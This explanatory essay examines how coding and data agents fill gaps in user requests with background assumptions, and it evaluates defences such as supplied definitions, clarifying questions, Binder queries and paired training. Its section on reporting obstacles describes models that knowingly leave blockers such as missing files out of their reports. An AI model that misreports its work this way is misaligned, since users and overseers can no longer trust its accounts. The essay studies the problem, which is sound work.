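People do not necessarily check code they can see. *GridBook*, by Srinivasa Ragavan, Hou and colleagues, let users write a spreadsheet formula as an English phrase, which a deep-learning system turned into an ordinary formula. The twenty data analysts who tried it could see the phrase, the formula and the result. According to Sarkar and colleagues, the analysts relied heavily on "eyeballing" the result instead of reading or testing the formula. The analysts also found the formulas hard to understand, even when they knew the formula language.

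Sarkar (2023), in *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming*, gives several reasons why showing people the code might still help. An error such as counting one row too few may be easier to find in code than in a conversation. People also trust a familiar function such as SUM because they know it always adds correctly. But Sarkar notes that people who program for their own use often accept a partly wrong program and correct its output by hand. This is sensible when they have seen the error, but it does not protect them from an assumption they have not noticed.

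Sarkar and colleagues call a related difficulty "fuzzy abstraction matching". Abstraction matching means choosing a wording with the right amount of detail for a system to carry out. Older systems accepted only a narrow range of commands, and users learned the limits because phrases outside that range usually failed. A large language model returns a program for nearly any request, from a vague sentence to step-by-step instructions. The matching becomes "fuzzy" because users no longer get a clear signal that their wording was too vague.

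The model's background knowledge makes this worse. If an employee asks for "sales by quarter" at a company that uses calendar quarters, the program will probably be right, so she learns to trust that wording and has no reason to be more precise next time. If she then moves to a company whose financial year starts in April, the same words may produce the wrong totals.

People may learn little even from a visible failure. One Copilot user asked for code to "binarize" an array and got a wrong result. The request worked after the user specified which value should become 1 and which should become 0. The user could conclude that the model could not handle the word, that it had swapped the two values, or that longer requests work better, and each conclusion would lead to a different habit.

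### Coding agents and larger programs

Users of today's coding agents face a similar problem with much larger programs. An agent can write a whole application from a few sentences, and many people now build software this way without reading the code. *From Prompting to Verification*, a 2026 survey of 162 such users, calls this practice "vibe coding" and reports that they judge software mainly by running it. Non-programmers, novices and professionals had broadly similar views of the code's quality. The survey concludes that these tools let more people make software without giving them the expertise to evaluate it.

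Professionals can be more careful. The experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) planned new features and reviewed the agents' work closely. By contrast, one person in an earlier study that it cites pasted 31 error messages in a row into the chat without trying to understand them. Unintended side effects can be harder to notice than those errors because they may not produce an error message.

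In *FlowCheck*, Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026) had three AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.7, build four small web applications and then change them in several stages. The researchers wrote down what they expected before each application was built and checked the results by hand. They found 23 distinct failures, many of them in applications that seemed to work.

In an image gallery, for example, all three systems saved a user's favorites by their position on the page instead of by image. The favorites looked right until the page reloaded, when the hearts marking them could appear on different images. In a scheduling application, the researchers first asked for a limit of one time slot per speaker, and later asked for slots to allow several speakers. All three systems dropped the original rule, although the two requirements do not conflict. A user would discover this only by trying to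 book the same speaker twice.

These failures may not come from world knowledge. Saving a position is a common programming shortcut, and the lost rule looks more like a failure to keep track of earlier requests. They still show how little a user can learn from a quick trial. Vir and colleagues found them by comparing each application with expectations written in advance, which most users don't have.

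Developers can also ask an agent what it has done. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed developers working with an agent on existing software. They asked the agent to explain its changes in 11 percent of their prompts and asked about existing code in 27 percent. The agent usually summarized its changes at the end without being asked, which may have made questions about them seem unnecessary. A summary helps only if it mentions the agent's assumption, and an agent may leave out a choice that seemed too ordinary to report.

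### What programmers believe their code does

In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Rothkopf and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between what people thought they had built and what the code did. They asked 14 programmers to add features to a website for managing conference papers. One task was to control who could see each paper, its authors, its reviewers and its reviews, and the other was to produce a ranked list of suitable reviewers. Each person did one task with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the other with Aporia, an experimental tool that asks yes-or-no questions about the design and keeps a list of the answers. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

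These tasks leave many choices open. For example, academic fields differ on whether reviewers should know who wrote a paper. Kasibatla and colleagues imagine an agent that hides the reviewers' names from the authors but not the authors' names from the reviewers. The agent mentions this in a long plan, and the user approves the plan without noticing that there was a choice to make.

After each task, the programmers had to describe the rules they had built without looking at the code or the website. One wrote that "unrelated users can see nothing", but the program hid only most of the information from such users and still let them open the paper itself. When programmers used Claude Code, an average of 12.1 percent of the rules they described were wrong in this way, or a little over one rule per person. When they used Aporia, the figure was 4.7 percent.

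The researchers also counted rules that were in the code but not in the programmer's description, a closer measure of unstated assumptions. One person did not mention how the website ranked reviewers, and the code sorted them alphabetically. Alphabetical order is a common default for a list of names, but it has nothing to do with who would review a paper well. People using Claude Code had an average of 2.57 such rules and those using Aporia had 1.71, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some programmers may have known about a rule and not written it down, so these figures probably overstate how much they had missed.

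Compared with the spreadsheet users of 2023, these people had much more programming experience and a far better model, and they could read the code, but they still had some false beliefs about what they had built. The two studies are too different to show whether people have become better or worse at noticing wrong assumptions. A more direct test would be to plant a known assumption in a program and count how many people find it, but neither study did this.

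Some participants first thought their design through when they answered the questionnaire, after their session with the agent was over. Seven of the 14 expressed doubts about their work with Claude Code while describing it. One realized that papers pass through many stages, each of which might need its own rules for authors and reviewers, and admitted, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." Users could do the same exercise before approving a plan by writing down from memory what the program should do for each kind of person, then comparing their notes with the plan.

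## Tests of measures meant to prevent the side effects

Users have to do the work themselves when they write down the expected behavior before approving a plan. Developers have also tried to build precautions into the tools. Developers can give the model missing definitions, have it ask questions, have it state the facts it recalls in a visible step, train it to follow unusual rules, or check the code it has written.

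### Supplying definitions and documentation

If the prompt defines a term, the model has less need to guess what it means. In the text-to-SQL tests, hints raised models' scores by 11 to 20 points, but people had written each hint for a specific question. A company's data tool has to find the right definition itself.

Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, describe a tool that tries to do this. OpenAI has about 70,000 datasets, many of them similar. One employee complained that some tables include logged-out users and others do not, so a model that counts users can write a flawless query for the wrong table. When an employee asks a question, the agent searches for relevant material and adds it to the prompt of its model, GPT-5.2. It draws on six sources:

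- column names, links between tables, and past queries
- descriptions of tables and columns by people who know them well
- notes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, derives from the code that produces each table
- company documents and messages, including the official definitions of important measures
- corrections from earlier conversations
- live queries to the database, for when the other information is missing or out of date

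The engineers considered the code that produces a table especially important because it shows whom a column called "users" counts, which the name alone does not. Saved corrections supply information that isn't in any document. In one case, the agent needed an exact piece of text to find the users in a certain experiment, but before it had a record of that text, it searched for something similar.

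In one example, the agent had to find the number of logged-in people who used ChatGPT's image generator each day. It finished in 1 minute 22 seconds with its saved corrections, but was still working after 22 minutes without them. The engineers also compare the agent's results with those of hand-written queries to catch declines in quality, but publish no accuracy figures.

According to VentureBeat, two engineers built the agent in three months. They could use documents and expert descriptions that OpenAI already had, but a company without written definitions would have to produce them first. Some saved corrections apply to every user, so a mistaken one could affect everyone's results until somebody edits it.

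The experiments with swapped operators showed that models do not always follow a rule they are given. Software libraries allow a more ordinary test, because their functions change between versions. *CodeUpdateArena* (2024) invented changes to functions in Python packages and put the new documentation in the prompt. Open code models, including versions of DeepSeek and Code Llama, still failed to use the changes when solving problems.

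*RustEvo* (2025) tested models on real changes to libraries for the programming language Rust. Models succeeded on 65.8 percent of tasks that needed a newly available function, but on only 38.0 percent of those that needed a function whose behavior had changed while its name and inputs stayed the same. Memory of a changed function's old behavior can mislead a model, which may explain the gap, though the tasks may also have differed in difficulty. Retrieving the documentation raised success by 13.5 percent on average for functions released after a model's training. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones probably follow documentation better.

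### Asking before writing code

No company writes everything down, so a model also has to recognize when a request leaves something unspecified. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CONTRA* on 419 programming tasks with missing requirements and 80 complete ones. Each incomplete task had a list of key questions a programmer should ask. The models could ask up to five questions before writing a program, and GPT-4o judged which questions matched the list.

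With only an instruction to ask a question or write the code, GPT-5.5 asked 15.1 percent of the key questions, and 59.3 percent of the questions it asked were key ones. It made a choice about most of the missing requirements without consulting the user.

An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, generates several programs from the request and asks a question if they behave differently. But programs can also behave differently because one has a bug, and on average about 83 percent of ClarifyGPT's questions were not on the list. The method also asks no question when the model's prior is so strong that all the programs behave the same way, even if the request leaves a real choice open.

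Fang and colleagues designed their method, CONTRA, to test each possible question separately:

1. The model lists possible questions about the request and writes two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops questions that do not concern what the program must do. It also drops those that the request already answers, but it has to quote the words that answer them.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and runs all six on the same inputs.
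4. It keeps the question if the two groups give different results for at least one input. A group's result counts only if at least two of its three programs agree on it.
5. It asks the remaining questions one at a time, and uses each reply to decide whether the next is still necessary.

For "sales by quarter", one group could use calendar quarters and the other a financial year that starts in April. A sale in February then falls in the first quarter for one group and the fourth for the other, so the question stays. Because the method imposes both answers, it can expose a choice the model would otherwise always make the same way. The rule about quoting the request also helps, because a model may treat a question as settled when only its background knowledge, not the request, settles it.

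The table shows the percentage of key questions that each model missed, and the percentage of its questions that were needless because they matched nothing on the list or repeated an earlier point:

| Model | Missed, simple prompt | Missed, CONTRA | Needless, simple prompt | Needless, CONTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 65.4 | 79.4 | 63.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 84.0 | 63.5 | 58.2 | 63.4 |
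| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9 | 63.3 | 40.7 | 49.9 |

Every model missed fewer key questions with CONTRA, but still missed more than half of them. The share of needless questions rose for Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5, though some of these may have been sensible questions missing from the list. The researchers ran all the models at low reasoning effort, so the models might do better at higher effort.

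The method takes a lot of computation, since ten possible questions can require 60 extra programs. Running the programs also removes some good questions. Without this step, GPT-5-mini missed only 61.1 percent of the key questions, but 72.0 percent of the questions it asked were unnecessary.

Agents working on long tasks have more chances to ask questions, but they may ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on 100 sessions for each of three models, using office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43 percent of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and halfway through Claude's. By then, an agent may have done much of its work based on a guess.

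Training can make agents ask clarifying questions more readily. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering on 85.6 percent of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions together, it judged correctly whether to ask 84 percent of the time. But the test used general requests to an assistant, and programming requests may be harder to judge.

The effect of missing information also depends on what kind is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote versions of 48 tasks in which the goal, the background information or the restrictions were vague or absent. They ran five models, each in four agent programs, for 20,160 runs in total. Without a clear goal, the share of runs that completed the task fell by 57.2 percentage points. Without clear restrictions, that share fell by only 2.1 points, but the share that obeyed the intended restrictions fell by 73.0 points.

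Some of that second drop was unavoidable, since no agent can reliably obey a ban that the user forgot to mention. But it shows why side effects are hard to prevent with questions: an agent that isn't told the goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, while one that isn't told about a restriction can finish the task without asking. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked a question then did as well as it did with complete instructions, much of the unfinished work would be completed, but most of the violations would remain.

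Asking the user more questions does not always help, even if the user has time to answer them. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that extra questions add irrelevant or unusable information to the prompt, which offsets the benefit of any useful information they add.

Developers therefore try to limit questions to the choices that matter. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can work on other parts of the task while it waits for a reply, but it postpones consequential decisions until it gets one. The company's data agent also asks about unclear requests, but it uses a default if nobody answers. If a user asks about business growth without giving dates, for example, it may use the last seven or 30 days. These defaults let the work continue, but the original problem returns unless the user notices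 which one the agent chose.

### Putting recalled facts in a separate step

Users can explain what they mean by "quarter", but few want to type out the member states of the European Union, so the model has to recall such facts. In an ordinary query, these facts appear in the middle of the code, where incorrect ones look no different from the rest.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to keep them apart in *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages*. Their system, Binder, adds a function to SQL that puts a question to a language model. A query for customers in the European Union could look like this:

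```sql
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE QA("map@Is it in the European Union?"; country) = 'yes';
```

The model answers the question for the values in the "country" column, and Binder puts the answers in a new column. The database then selects the rows with "yes". A made-up example of the new column shows the advantage:

| Country | Is it in the European Union? |
|---|---|
| France | yes |
| Norway | no |
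| United Kingdom | yes |

The last answer has been wrong since 2020. A reader of this column can find and correct the mistake without changing the rest of the query. In ordinary SQL, the same mistake would be one extra name in a list of 28.

Binder was somewhat more accurate than ordinary SQL in its first tests. On WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, Codex answered 64.6 percent correctly with Binder and 61.1 percent with SQL alone. Many of these questions need no outside facts, so a large gain was unlikely. The test doesn't measure whether Binder makes wrong facts easier for people to find, which is its main benefit for preventing side effects.

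LOTUS, a later system by Patel, Jha and colleagues (2024), offers similar functions for tables in Python. A programmer can filter customers with the sentence "{country} is in the European Union", and a model judges whether it is true for each row. Biswal and colleagues used LOTUS for the hand-written programs that did better than SQL on their knowledge questions.

Separate model calls take time and money. For a million customers in 60 countries, a system needs only 60 calls if it calls the model once per country, but a million if the model has to judge a different comment from each customer. LOTUS reduces the cost by using a smaller model for the easy rows.

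This measure works only if whoever writes the program, a person or a model, recognizes that a step depends on outside knowledge. Codex treated counting the letters "STS" as an ordinary calculation. With Binder, it could still have written the same rule in plain SQL, leaving no separate answers to check.

### Training on contradictory rules

In Face/Off, Shen and colleagues tried to weaken the habit itself through training, but this also made the models worse at using good names. A better training set would teach a model to use its background knowledge unless the prompt contradicts it.

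Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, tried to prevent these side effects in Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the rules are words on the board. If the words "WALL IS STOP" are in a row, walls block the way. The player can push the words to break this rule or make a new one. In a level with the rule "LAVA IS SAFE", a model has to ignore what it has learned about lava.

The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, to write the rules of a level as a Python program. An ordinary search program then used this code to find the moves that win the level. The training set had about 600 examples in pairs. Both examples in a pair had the same board but contradictory rules, so they needed different code. Reduced to the one line that matters, a pair might look like this:

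```python
blocks_movement = {"wall"}   # WALL IS STOP
blocks_movement = set()      # WALL IS PASS
```

A model that looks only at the board will get one of the two wrong. The training loss makes this expensive:

loss = −log P(usual code | board, usual rule) − 2 log P(unusual code | board, unusual rule)

Suppose the model assigns solid walls a probability of 90 percent regardless of the rule. With natural logarithms, its loss is 0.11 + 2 × 2.30, or about 4.7, where the factor of 2 gives the unusual example more weight. If the model instead assigns a probability of 90 percent to whichever code fits the rule, its loss is about 0.3. It can therefore greatly reduce its loss by using the rule.

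Xu and colleagues compared this with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. They also tested people who had watched a tutorial. The table shows the percentage of levels solved:

| Levels | Number | Ordinary fine-tuning | Paired examples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rules | 45 | 88.9 | 93.3 | 95.6 |
| Rules that contradict expectations | 45 | 60.0 | 75.6 | 82.2 |
| Rules that change during the level | 50 | 48.0 | 62.0 | 78.0 |

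The pairs helped most where the rules were unusual, and they did not make the model worse at ordinary levels. But the model solved only seven more levels in each of the two harder groups. Either result alone could be due to chance, although together they make a real effect more likely.

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 31.1 percent of the levels with contradictory rules by writing a program for each one. This comparison favors the small model, because a search program did the small model's planning. TheoryCoder, an earlier system that also writes the rules as code for a planner, solved 53.3 percent with GPT-4o and needed several attempts at the code for each level.

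In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues tested whether it helps to state a rule as code instead of English. They calculated the probability of the move that follows the rule minus the probability of the move that fits a word's usual meaning. With rules in English, the result for Llama 3 fell from −0.10 for the smallest model to −0.18 for the largest, another case of inverse scaling. With rules as code, it rose from 0.09 to 0.29.

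However, the smallest Qwen model did much better with English (0.48) than with code (0.10). If the result for larger models holds outside the game, which would be easy to test, a company might get better programs by giving its definition of "active customer" as a line of SQL instead of a sentence.

The trained model did well on new boards and on some new combinations of rules, but all of them came from the same game. A program can generate pairs of contradictory rules for a puzzle game automatically, but Xu and colleagues warn that such pairs may take a lot of work to create elsewhere. Some business conventions might be simple enough to pair this way. For example, a developer could take one sales table and one request, define the financial year differently in each half of the pair, and generate the correct query for both. Developers can't prepare pairs for every word that a company might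 use in its own way, so the method would have to teach the model to follow definitions in general.

### Filters, package checks and tests

The remaining measures act on a finished program, or on a suggestion just before the user sees it. The first version of Copilot checked prompts and suggestions against a hidden list of about 1,170 words. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, decoded the list in 2021. It contained many slurs, but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist" and "liberal".

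The filter could therefore block a harmless list of countries. It would have let through an admissions function that favored applicants with rich parents, because such code needs no offensive words. The filter takes little compute, but it checks only vocabulary, and most of the social assumptions found in the audits were in the program's logic.

Package checks are more precise, since a package is either on the official list or not. But attackers can register invented names, so a cautious company may allow only packages that its staff have approved. This causes a delay whenever someone needs a new one. Spracklen and colleagues also fine-tuned a DeepSeek model on answers with real packages. Its rate of invented packages fell from 16.1 to 2.7 percent, but it became worse at writing code.

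Neither check can show whether a program does what the user wanted. Programmers use tests for that, and coding agents often write their own. These tests can catch crashes and arithmetic errors, but if the agent misunderstood the request, it may write the same misunderstanding into the tests.

If the prompt doesn't say that the company's weekend is Friday and Saturday, a model might write a program that treats Sunday as a day off and a test that expects the same. The program would then pass the test even though Sunday is a workday there.

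Some made-up numbers show how little the pass means. Suppose the model assumes a Saturday and Sunday weekend 90 percent of the time, and makes this choice separately for the program and the test:

| Program | Test | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weekend | Wrong weekend | 81% | Pass |
| One right | The other wrong | 18% | Fail |
| Right weekend | Right weekend | 1% | Pass |

The model's test fails in 18 percent of cases, which gives someone a reason to check the program. But almost 99 percent of the programs that pass are wrong. If the model reads its own program before writing the test, the program will probably pass even more often. A second model may not help much either, because it has learned from much of the same text.

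A better test uses information that the model did not supply. For example, someone in the payroll office could provide five dates and the correct overtime pay for each. OpenAI's engineers similarly check their data agent against queries that people wrote by hand. These tests take human time, and people have to choose cases in which the likely assumption gives the wrong answer. If all five dates were ordinary Wednesdays, the test would not show whether the code calculates weekend overtime correctly.

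### Reporting assumptions and obstacles

A model can also state its assumptions for the user to check. OpenAI's data agent summarizes its assumptions and steps next to each answer and links to the results of its queries. This requires less of users than the "Final check" switch in the spreadsheet study, where they had to recognize outside knowledge themselves.

A language model selects what to include in its own summary, and it may leave out a filter that seems routine. In this respect, the summary is less dependable than a grounded utterance, which a conventional program derives from the code.

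Recent models leave out things that users need to know. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, these models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's summary of the card, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says the models were aware of the obstacles they omitted.

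A missing file can lead to a side effect of background knowledge. Suppose the file contains a company's definition of an active customer. An agent that cannot open it may write its own definition and deliver a program that runs. If the agent's report doesn't mention the missing file, the user will assume the program follows the company's definition.

OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions, so the models can report more than they do by default with little extra effort. An instruction to report obstacles may help less with assumptions. An agent usually knows when it could not open a file, but it may not recognize that a common reading of a word is an assumption.

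### One request and five measures

An employee asks an agent to "list our active customers in the Bay Area". The company is made up, and so are these four rows from its table:

| name | city | is_active | last_order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Books | Oakland | 1 | March 2023 |
| Birch Dental | Vallejo | 1 | October 2026 |
| Cedar Foods | San Jose | 1 | November 2026 |
| Dune Travel | Santa Cruz | 1 | September 2026 |

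The model's first attempt looks reasonable:

```sql
SELECT name FROM customers
WHERE is_active = 1
  AND city IN ('San Francisco', 'Oakland', 'San Jose', 'Berkeley');
```

It returns Alder Books and Cedar Foods. Alder Books should not be on the list, because this company calls a customer active if the customer has ordered something in the past year, and the column "is_active" only records whether the customer can still log in. The list should also include Birch Dental, because Vallejo is in one of the nine counties that usually make up the San Francisco Bay Area, but the model left Vallejo out.

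Here is what each measure would do about the two phrases:

| Measure | "Active" | "Bay Area" |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied definitions | Corrects it if the company has written its definition down | Helps only if the company has its own list of cities |
| Clarifying questions | Can reveal the two meanings | Can settle borderline cities, but not recover a forgotten one |
| Separate recall | Misses it | Catches the omission of Vallejo |
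| Training on contradictory rules | Makes the model more likely to follow a definition in the prompt | Adds no missing cities |
| Checks on the output | Catch it if a test or report brings it up | Catch it if a test or report brings it up |

With the definition in the prompt, the model should filter by "last_order", which removes Alder Books from the results. The column name "is_active" still biases the model toward the old query, and the kind of training Xu and colleagues tested might help it resist. If the company has no written definition, the agent needs to ask for one. CONTRA would probably keep this question, because programs for the two meanings give different results for Alder Books.

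Asking the employee a question would not restore Vallejo to the list, because the model left the city out without being uncertain about it. With a Binder query, the model would answer "Is it in the San Francisco Bay Area?" for each city in the table, including Vallejo. The query would not help with "active", because a column called "is_active" appears to need no outside knowledge.

A word filter and a package check would not flag any problem in the first attempt. A test written by the same model would probably use "is_active" again. A colleague in sales could catch both mistakes by checking two known customers, since Birch Dental should be on the list and Alder Books should not. The agent could also report that it had used "is_active" and searched four cities, so that the employee could object to either choice.

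Whether to include Dune Travel is still a matter of choice, because Santa Cruz lies outside the nine counties but some people count it as part of the Bay Area. The employee may want it on the list if she is planning visits to customers, and the agent can find that out only by asking her.
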